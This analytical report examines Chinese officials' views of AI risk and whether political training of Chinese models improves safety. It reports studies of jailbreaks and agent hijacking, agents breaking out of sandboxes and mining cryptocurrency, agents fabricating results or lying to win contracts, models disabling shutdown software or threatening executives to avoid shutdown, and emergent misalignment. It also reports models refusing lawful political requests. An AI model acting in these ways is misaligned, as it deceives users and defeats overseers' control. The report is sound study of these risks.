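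Arcesati finds it unclear whether Xi had alignment in mind, and points to an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. In that essay, human control included preserving people's own judgement and power in an age of AI. This concern is serious, but a government that shared it would not necessarily spend more on intent alignment, because even perfectly obedient machines could erode human judgement.

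Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a small but real change in July. Leaders used to mention safety near the bottom of their speeches, if at all, and Xi had now put it high up. In her account, Chinese officials treated the dangers of the most capable models as remote while Chinese models lagged, and began to take them more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier. This would explain why official concern about loss of control kept growing in years when the government was otherwise relaxing its rules. But Lu also thought China needs to engage with concerns other countries share for them to accept it as a leader in AI, and she could not tell whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

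Xi's promises in the speech are more informative than his description of the risks. He announced 5,000 places on AI training programmes for developing countries over five years, a weather warning system for 30 countries and several regional cooperation centres, but nothing comparable for research on keeping AI under control. He also encouraged open source, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China found notable because people had begun to ask whether Chinese companies could afford to keep releasing their models openly, or do so safely. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it. A leader who mainly feared losing control of AI would presumably hesitate to encourage such releases, unless he thought current models were too weak to be dangerous. Schaefer nevertheless expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies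 may publish.

### Opponents or machines

Xi has been vague about the risks of AI, but two other officials have given longer lists. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the CAC. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Twelve days earlier Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, gave a press conference about AI risks. The table gives both lists in their original order. Chen's comes from 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a reprint on a financial news site, and Wang's from 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), which carries the state television report.

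| | Chen Yixin, Ministry of State Security | Wang Lihong, CAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threats to political security, such as deepfakes and rumours spread by "hostile forces" | Flaws in the technology itself, such as opaque reasoning and bias |
| 2 | Faster and cheaper cyberattacks | A leap in capability that upends cybersecurity and brings a risk of extreme loss of control |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks of data | AI agents that take actions and that attackers can hijack |
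| 4 | Foreign monopolies and restrictions on technology | Misuse, from false information to risky biology |
| 5 | Disruption of social governance, such as opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility | "Technological hegemony", including export controls |
| 6 | The transformation of warfare | |

Chen's six risks do not include an AI that escapes human control. In five of them, the danger comes from what people or foreign states do with AI. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI attacks AI. He also worried that outsiders could take over the permissions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Chinese users call "the lobster", and obtain users' data. His fifth risk comes closest to a problem with AI itself, because it includes opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.

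His proposals follow from this list. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that he asked for more Party control over AI and stricter government supervision. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also proposed a national platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, and more research into AI's basic principles, chips and software. Most of that research would make Chinese AI more capable and less dependent on foreign suppliers. The proposal most relevant to loss of control is for specific laws that cover research and development as well as use. These laws could apply to the powerful models that companies keep in-house, which the Interim Measures don't cover.

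Wang Lihong was much more direct about misbehaving machines. The official said several technology giants had recently disclosed incidents in which agents broke out of sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them, and gained access to outsiders' real systems. Wang said extreme loss of control therefore needed "high vigilance" (高度警惕). Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* also reports Wang's view that the danger is shifting from harmful content to autonomous action.

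The two lists differ partly because Chen and the CAC have different jobs. Chen runs an intelligence service, so he naturally focuses on spies and saboteurs, and the order of his list shouldn't be taken as the leadership's ranking. More surprisingly, the clearer warning about disobedient machines came from the CAC, whose chatbot tests are almost entirely about content. At least one senior CAC official now says loss of control has already happened, though as part of a cybersecurity problem.

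What the state would pay for depends partly on which fear is stronger. Officials who fear opponents will want content filters, tools for tracing deepfakes, domestic chips and better network defences. The government could buy all of these without learning whether its own systems obey when unsupervised. The two fears overlap when an opponent takes over an agent. An agent that works for the state must be able to tell its operators' instructions from an intruder's, which is part of doing what its operators want. But training it to ignore intruders would not stop it from making up repairs to meet its own target, as the city's agent did.

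Diplomacy also affects what officials say in public. Chen's essay came out shortly before Xi was due to meet President Trump in Washington on 24 September, with talks on AI safety expected beforehand. In an article carried by Infobae, Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, interpreted the essay as meaning that Beijing would not trade political security for an international safety agreement. Bloomberg found no sign that the essay was timed to coincide with the American companies' calls for a slower pace, and the essay did not mention them.

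At almost the same time, Mint reports, China was dismissing American warnings about AI as fearmongering. The foreign ministry has reason to play down dangers that Americans cite when restricting chip sales to China, while Xi gains from sounding responsible in front of foreign guests. China's public statements may therefore exaggerate official concern on some occasions and understate it on others. Similar caution applies to American statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about the dangers of AI and also supports chip restrictions that would widen the American lead. His fears may be sincere, but they fit his company's interests.

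### Scientists who warn and scientists who doubt

If China's leaders are learning about loss of control, it is probably from senior scientists. The Carnegie researchers traced much of the official concern to them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* shows that Chinese scientists are discussing AI's risks, and that some of this discussion predates ChatGPT. This contradicts Thomas Mahnken, the head of a Washington defence think tank, who told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was no parallel conversation about those risks in China.

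Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University helped found the field of AI in China in the 1970s. In 2022 he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots were nearly as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to steer, and he called the problem immediate. He has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and said that such machines should therefore be restricted. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial as well as a scientific reason to stress the danger.

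Zhang also thinks machines cannot become truly intelligent while completely obeying human control, because they need some freedom and initiative. This is a problem for the argument that a controlling state will make AI obedient. A government that accepted his view would have to choose how much obedience to give up for capability, much like the dictator choosing his vizier. If he is right, more spending on alignment could not remove this conflict. Many alignment researchers would disagree with him, since an agent can use its own initiative to pursue somebody else's goals.

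Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory that has produced little safety research. In 2015 he wrote about a "superbrain" that could surpass human intelligence and improve itself, and he hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI, which they traced to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable machine "consciousness". In 2023 he signed an open letter, organised by the American Future of Life Institute, that asked laboratories to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but doubted that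 this would happen.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, came to the subject later. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He and his co-authors also sort safety methods into three layers. In the first, developers train a model to be roughly aligned; in the second, they intervene in it; and in the third, the model reflects on its own values and the consequences of its actions. Logogram finds this scheme too general to be a plan. Some of its methods, such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, are still research goals. Even so, Zhou is asking for the balance between safety and capability that the case for a Chinese advantage predicts, though that he has to ask suggests safety is behind.

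Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, speaks openly of "existential risks". According to *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), he gave the example of a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down. This concern is very close to the problem that intent alignment is meant to solve, and is clearly different from a concern about forbidden content.

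Censorship makes such statements harder to interpret, but Logogram argues convincingly that they are not a show for foreigners. Most of the scientists' remarks came from speeches and articles in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Experts avoid contradicting settled Party policy and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not yet taken a clear position, and loss of control has been one of these. Some may still be talking about safety mainly to join an international circle of farsighted thinkers. Logogram considers this more likely when a scientist's interest is recent and his statements have little substance, so Huang's decade of writing is better evidence of sincere concern than one speech would be.

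Many prominent Chinese critics of AI worry about things other than losing control of it. Fu describes economists and officials who fear waste, unemployment and disappointing growth. Mei Hong of Peking University says people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said in 2025 that large models still had far to go before they could serve as production tools. Xi asked a conference in July 2025 whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Fu also cites a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in March 2023, in which most experts had negative attitudes towards the development of large language models. The survey appeared before China's first chatbot and measured attitudes towards only that technology, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese researchers now think about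 loss of control.

Doubts about what AI can do tend to weaken the case for alignment. A planner who thinks language models are mostly hype has no reason to spend heavily on keeping them under control. He might cut wasteful projects to save money, which could slow the race.

### An optimistic public

Surveys of the public show how much pressure a government might face to act. According to The New York Times, a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries found that 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The newspaper reports that other polls have found similar gaps, but it doesn't give KPMG's sample size for each country or the exact wording of the question. A question about overall benefits also can't show how many people fear losing control of AI, because someone who expects better medical care and slightly fears a catastrophe could answer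 either way.

Self-censorship is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If only 35% of Chinese respondents really thought the benefits outweighed the risks, the same share as in the United States, just over half of the remaining 65% would have had to hide their opinion to produce the 69% figure. Some may well have done so, but half is a lot for a question that doesn't mention the Party.

Censorship can also shape what people sincerely believe, since those who rarely hear bad news about a technology may think well of it. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared concern about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites' hostility to machines. China also has no independent trade unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West.

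Chinese people also have ordinary reasons to be optimistic about AI. Most leading Chinese models are free to use, driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities, and many people associate new technology with the rise in living standards during their lifetimes. Americans who fear AI will take their jobs may know no more about the risk of losing control of it than Chinese people who enjoy using a free chatbot.

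Public opinion therefore gives the Chinese government less reason to demand safer AI than it gives American politicians, who also have to face voters. But some Chinese parents told the newspaper that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit a harmful model. If such a product did serious harm, these parents might blame the government as well as the company. The Party therefore has a reason to prevent accidents that people would notice, and to hide any that happen.

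## Whether political training makes Chinese models safer in tests

For several years, Chinese companies have trained their models to respect political limits, so researchers can test the models for wider effects. If this work also improves safety, the models should be harder to misuse or hijack, and less likely to deceive their operators, than they would be without it.

The ideal experiment would give political training to only one of two copies of the same model, then compare how they behave. Most published tests instead compare finished models from different companies. Those models also differ in capability, how much their developers spent on other safety work, and whether anyone can download them. Any of these differences could hide an effect of political training or look like one.

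### Refusals about China

Chinese models behave very differently when a political request concerns China. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) answered in English. The table shows how often they refused.

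| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the Chinese result, because the same models mostly helped with the same request when it was set elsewhere. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the petition was set in China, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels.

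The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

The models are cruder than the censors, however. They refused 42% of the requests to criticise a government without organising anyone, even though they could usually tell criticism from organising. When asked to label such criticism, three of the four correctly classified it as harmless in this sense 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a ruler learns about grievances and bad officials from the criticism he permits, so a model that blocks it deprives him of information.

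The American models were also more cautious about China, although nobody required them to uphold core socialist values. They may have learned from ordinary text that organising a petition in China can be dangerous for the organiser, and some of the Chinese models' caution could come from the same source. But the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy was 62 percentage points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, so subtracting the American gap would still leave 39 points. The experiment can't show how much of the remainder comes from regulation, because the researchers did not observe how the companies trained their models.

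Refusal rates can mislead in other ways. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' gap shrank to about 20 points, partly because they more often deflected the question or gave heavily qualified help. They did this in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested questions about political figures and found that models from Chinese companies refused more often when the figure was Chinese. But Claude and GPT refused more often when the question was in Chinese, and some refusals occurred only because the model did not know who the politician was.

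### False answers

False answers are more worrying for alignment than refusals, because they might teach a model to deceive.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media to five Chinese chatbots. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, the chatbots failed to correct the claims, either by repeating them or by evading the question, 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. NewsGuard also put only two of the ten claims to ten Western chatbots, and almost all of them contradicted the claims.

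The most systematic figures come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI asks models political questions and measures how many misleading Party talking points appear in their answers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1. With a larger set of questions, CAISI found in late 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A developer that wanted a model to hold the Party's opinions would presumably want that in every language, so this pattern looks more like training for the Chinese market, where the regulator tests the model.

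Political control can also make a model less informative without making it lie. *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*, The Free Press Journal's summary of an East Asia Forum article, describes research that put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The article calls the resulting disadvantage for Chinese AI a "stability tax". It adds that censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's open-weight models privately. Filters on the company's website therefore can't be the whole explanation, though they might have been for the chatbots Yu tested in early 2024.

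### Limits that outlast retraining

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models are popular with Japanese companies, which train them further on Japanese text and sell or release the results. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, tested whether Qwen's political limits survive this further training. They used 300 questions from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for the regulator's safety standard. The questions covered the three risks in that standard that plainly concern the Party's hold on power. All the models answered in Chinese.

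The 17 Chinese models refused or expressed a reservation on 40.7% of the 300 questions, compared with 11.7% for four Japanese models built on Qwen and 5.8% for four Western models. So further training for a different market seems to have removed most of the reluctance, but not all of it.

Ito and Takaguchi used a rough method. They searched the answers for set phrases, including "As an AI language model", which developers in many countries have taught their models to say. This method would have counted fluent propaganda as a normal answer. All four Western models belonged to Meta's Llama series, so testing other Western models might have narrowed or widened the gap.

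Another study found no such persistence. CTGT, an American AI company, trained a new model on answers that DeepSeek V4 Flash had produced. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that evidence showed they existed. CTGT makes customised models for companies, so it has some interest in the result, although it says its products do not use Chinese models. The two studies are compatible because the Japanese companies started with Qwen's weights, which already contained its political training, whereas CTGT's model learned only from a sample of DeepSeek's answers.

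If a few months of ordinary commercial training can erode a political limit that a company had strong legal reasons to instil, it may also erode other safety training. Political compliance that lasts only until the next round of training would be a poor model for the obedience the Party supposedly needs.

### Values that stay American

Political training could also change a model's general moral outlook. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One asks people to rate 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, such as that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The other consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Each model took every version of each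 survey 20 times. The versions were in Chinese or English, and the model was told to answer as a Chinese person, told to answer as an American, or given no such instruction.

The researchers then compared the models with people. The first survey had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, and the second from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants. After adjusting for the tendency of some people and models to give high ratings to everything, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each person's answers and each model's. This measure is 1 when two sets of answers have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

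On both surveys, both Chinese and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, Chinese models were closer to Americans by about 0.285 and American models by about 0.315, so the difference between the two groups of models was only a tenth of their shared leaning. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese reduced the leaning slightly.

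This is good evidence that training on a few hundred political subjects does not give a model the ordinary moral opinions of Chinese people. The likely reason is that developers in both countries train on much of the same text, a large part of it in English. The result doesn't show that Chinese models reject the Party's politics, because Haslett and colleagues left out the survey's questions on political regimes and security, which had no Chinese answers. Their other survey is a weak measure of national differences, since the average Chinese answers on it were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A model's ratings from 1 to 10 also provide little evidence of what it will do when it has a task and some tools.

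Intent alignment doesn't require a shared outlook. The city's agent could have had very Chinese opinions about family and still have made up repairs. The result is more useful as a sign that the effects of narrow political training mostly stay narrow, which makes such training less likely to improve safety in general or to cause broad damage.

### Resistance to misuse and hijacking

Earlier sections allowed that engineers who learn to defend a chatbot's political limits learn something about defending other limits. Liu and colleagues tested part of this idea. They used an automated search to reword requests that models had refused, without changing their purpose, and counted how often the models then helped. Across the ten models, those that refused most often at first were no harder to get around. The Chinese models helped with most of the English requests they had initially refused. Only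 Claude and Gemini were both strict and hard to get around, though they were not the strictest. Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and ten models is a small sample for finding a correlation. But if Chinese companies can't stop determined users from getting around their political limits, their engineers have learned little that they could apply to other limits.

US government evaluations of DeepSeek's models had similar results. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with nearly all openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with fewer than one in ten. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow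 an attacker's instructions in a simulated environment. The agent result is more relevant to alignment than the jailbreak result, because a hijacked agent is no longer working for its user.

DeepSeek's most secure model was R1-0528, which CAISI later described as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. This slightly favours the carry-over argument, but it could easily be a coincidence, because the comparison covers only three models from one company and R1-0528 was also a later and generally improved version of R1.

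Chinese models have since become more robust, at least in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded against the model. Against attacks CAISI developed specially, the model lasted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it helped with offensive tasks when their purpose was less obvious. It answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models but more than the American ones.

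Z.ai and DeepSeek have to satisfy the same political standard, so that standard can't explain the difference between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's weaker models. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's own technical papers put its model's failure rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, which is also Chinese, and from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company's choices and abilities seem to matter a great deal.

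It would help to know whether the most censored of the newer Chinese models are also the most secure. In an August letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capability, security and safeguards but not answers to political questions.

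CAISI's choice of what to publish may be less neutral than its tests. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. When NIST published an evaluation of DeepSeek, the Commerce Secretary used it to say that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". None of this makes the measurements wrong, and the favourable findings about GLM-5.2 suggest that CAISI does not simply look for faults.

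### Open weights, filters and budgets

Much of the gap between Chinese and American models in these tests may have nothing to do with politics. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its website. In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed American models as the public gets them, with their filters for dangerous requests. This comparison is fair for someone worried about misuse, since anyone can run GLM-5.2 without filters, but it understates how well Z.ai's training worked.

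Open release probably doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's poor results, because gpt-oss, one of the four American models in that evaluation, was also open-weight. DeepSeek's model complied with nearly all of the malicious requests. If NIST's American figure is a simple average of the four models, gpt-oss complied with at most about a third of those requests, even if the other three refused everything.

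In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. The test doesn't compare the two countries' safeguards, because the institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure capability. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, says that the British institute also found DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking easy to get around. That supports the American finding because it comes from a different government, although Britain is an American ally and works closely with CAISI.

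Smaller safety budgets probably explain some of the remaining difference. Chinese companies rarely publish results that would show how much testing they do. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which notes that companies may test in private. Meeting the political standard may also take staff away from work on preventing hijacking or misuse. None of the tests can separate this effect from the effect of a company having less money.

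Differences in capability also complicate the comparison. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on a test from April 2026. A less capable model may look less safe because it is easier to fool, but it may also look safer because it is worse at deceiving anyone or escaping.

### Deception and shutdown

Tests in which nobody attacks the model are the most relevant to loss of control. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. Most of these cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failure, according to the review, which The Straits Times published as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had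 escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded a real shutdown.

In a March 2026 experiment, researchers at Beihang University, Peking University and other institutions had AI agents compete for a customer's contract. Each agent had information on what its product could do and what the customer needed. Agents using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, compared with 84% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88% for Kimi-K2. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The American models in the experiment gave similar results.

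Lying to win a contract may be what a dishonest operator wants, so the experiment is better evidence about social alignment than about intent alignment. A study by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology is closer to the case of the city's agent. The researchers gave 11 agents tasks that they could not complete properly because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Instead of reporting the failure, agents built on both Chinese and American models guessed at answers, simulated results or fabricated files. The researchers told Reuters that this differed from an ordinary mistake because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

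Chinese models did about as well as American ones in these two experiments. If training for political obedience produced a general habit of obedience, they should have done better. The result is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit, though there could still be a small one. A Chinese model might have done worse without its political training, but we can't check that from Reuters' account.

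The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes a rare public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun's researchers thought the model's drive to finish its job could override its caution.

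The 2% figure is encouraging because it suggests that the model mostly treated the shutdown as an obstacle and would give way to a clear order. But an operator who warns a system that it is about to stop would normally expect it to stop without a further order. In a longer task, the model also closed another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun found that this version did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, but cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise a test, so its ordinary behaviour may be worse.

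Incidents outside tests are harder to compare. OpenAI's agents have broken into the systems of other organisations, and no incident as serious is publicly known from a Chinese laboratory. However, the developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, found in 2026 that it had connected to an outside computer and used their machines to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, until security systems stopped it. DeepSeek said in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that incidents in China might not become public, so fewer known incidents there could mean safer models, weaker models or less reporting.

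*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) offers a more precise way to make such comparisons. It assesses 13 frontier models and finds that the risk depends on more than their capabilities. A model is dangerous when it has objectives that differ from its operators', the practical ability to act on them, and weak controls around it. The framework's measure correlated at 0.57 with models' behaviour across scenarios that included covert scheming and cooperation between agents against their overseers. This moderate correlation is useful for comparing groups of models but too weak to certify one as safe. The framework also explains why political compliance predicts so little, since a list of forbidden subjects affects neither the controls around an agent nor most of the objectives it might acquire.

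### Whether political training can make a model worse

Political training could also do harm. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics, but the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this.

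The broad change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's attitude to its users.

By this reasoning, the effect on safety depends largely on whether a company teaches political limits through refusals or through falsehoods. A model that has read about the detention camps in Xinjiang and learns to tell users there is no evidence for them is like the assistant that hides flaws in its code. Chinese models both refuse and mislead. Liu and colleagues found mostly refusals in English, while CAISI found false or misleading claims in a minority of answers. The limit on how often models may refuse harmless questions about China may make companies more likely to teach falsehoods.

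CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported possible signs of such damage in November 2025. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and varied who or what they were said to be for. When the request had no politically sensitive details, about 19% of the code had serious security flaws. When the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%. The model also often refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the program in full. CrowdStrike used the open-weight version, so DeepSeek's website filters were not responsible.

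CrowdStrike suggested emergent misalignment as one possible cause but did not claim to have shown it. The reported rise of more than 40% was also only eight percentage points. The company tried many descriptions, and the largest of many measured differences is usually partly due to chance. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection against insecure software. The result justifies further investigation, but it is too weak to rely on until independent researchers replicate it. Liu and colleagues' method would suit that work well, because changing only the place names would show whether the model writes worse code for Tibet than for an equally unfamiliar region of another country.

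If the effect is real, it would also harm the Chinese state. The operator of an industrial control system in Tibet is most likely a Chinese company or government agency, and it would get weaker software because of training meant to protect the Party. Officials would then have a reason to care about the effect even if they were unconcerned about free speech.

The missing experiment is feasible because so many Chinese models are open-weight. A laboratory could take a Qwen model that Alibaba has not yet fine-tuned and train one copy on the political practice questions that Ito and Takaguchi used, and another on the same number of refusals about ordinary crimes. It could make two versions of the political copy, one trained to decline and the other to give false answers, then test all the copies on insecure code, broken tools and shutdown. If the copy trained to decline behaved better than an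 untrained one, but no better than the copy trained on ordinary crimes, the benefit would come from safety training in general, which American companies also do.

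## What Chinese developers and laboratories do about safety

If the Party wants obedient AI badly enough to make companies pay for it, Chinese companies should be doing more about safety than their American rivals, or at least catching up with them. Outsiders can't see the companies' safety budgets, so they have to judge by what the companies publish and promise, and by when they hold a model back.

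### Grades and published results

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, asks outside experts to grade leading developers in its AI Safety Index on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling much more capable systems, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company received more than a D for its plans to control more capable systems.

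These grades don't support the claim that China's system produces more careful developers, but country alone doesn't explain them either. Meta and xAI work under the same government as Anthropic but did about as badly as the Chinese companies. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both failed five months earlier, so they had since either improved or begun to publish more.

The index depends heavily on what companies disclose. In its July 2025 edition, the institute acknowledged that the index rewards self-governance and openness, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less need to regulate themselves because the state already does. This is a fair defence of their low grades for governance but not of their grades for controlling advanced systems, because Chinese regulators don't test whether companies can do that.

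The most quoted figure about Chinese safety testing comes from SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, which found published safety results for 3.6% of 857 model releases. Thorbecke repeats the figure without mentioning that every release came from a Chinese company. According to The Indian Express, the firm examined nine developers from 2021 to 15 September 2026 and gave no comparable figure for American developers. The count alone therefore can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones.

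It also includes much more than flagship models. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reports that 741 of the releases were for products and 116 were for research, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a thorough test of only the largest would therefore score 10%, while a company that releases only the largest and publishes the same test would score 100%. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

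In other respects, the standard behind the 3.6% was lenient. A release could qualify with a single number for toxic language, even if the developer had tested nothing else. Only nine of the 31 qualifying releases had a result by launch day, when it could still have helped someone decide whether to use the model. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

The firm also found that, by mid-September, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful than the previous one because it doesn't depend on how many versions a company releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety reports for some of their major launches, so the leading American companies were ahead on public testing for the worst dangers.

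*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a study of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, shows how much the definition matters. Nearly all the models had a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model, and 75.2% of the cards had fields about safety. But the researchers searched for safety-related words, which a developer can include without testing anything. They also found that developers often buried safety information in general files.

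### Tests that nobody publishes

Companies can also test a model without publishing the results. Arab48 notes that DeepSeek's public account of its training describes safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal systems for managing risk. In 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, and had not published the results. If the report is right, a count of publications would leave out some of China's most relevant safety work. But nobody outside DeepSeek can say how demanding the tests were, or whether a bad result would have delayed a model's release.

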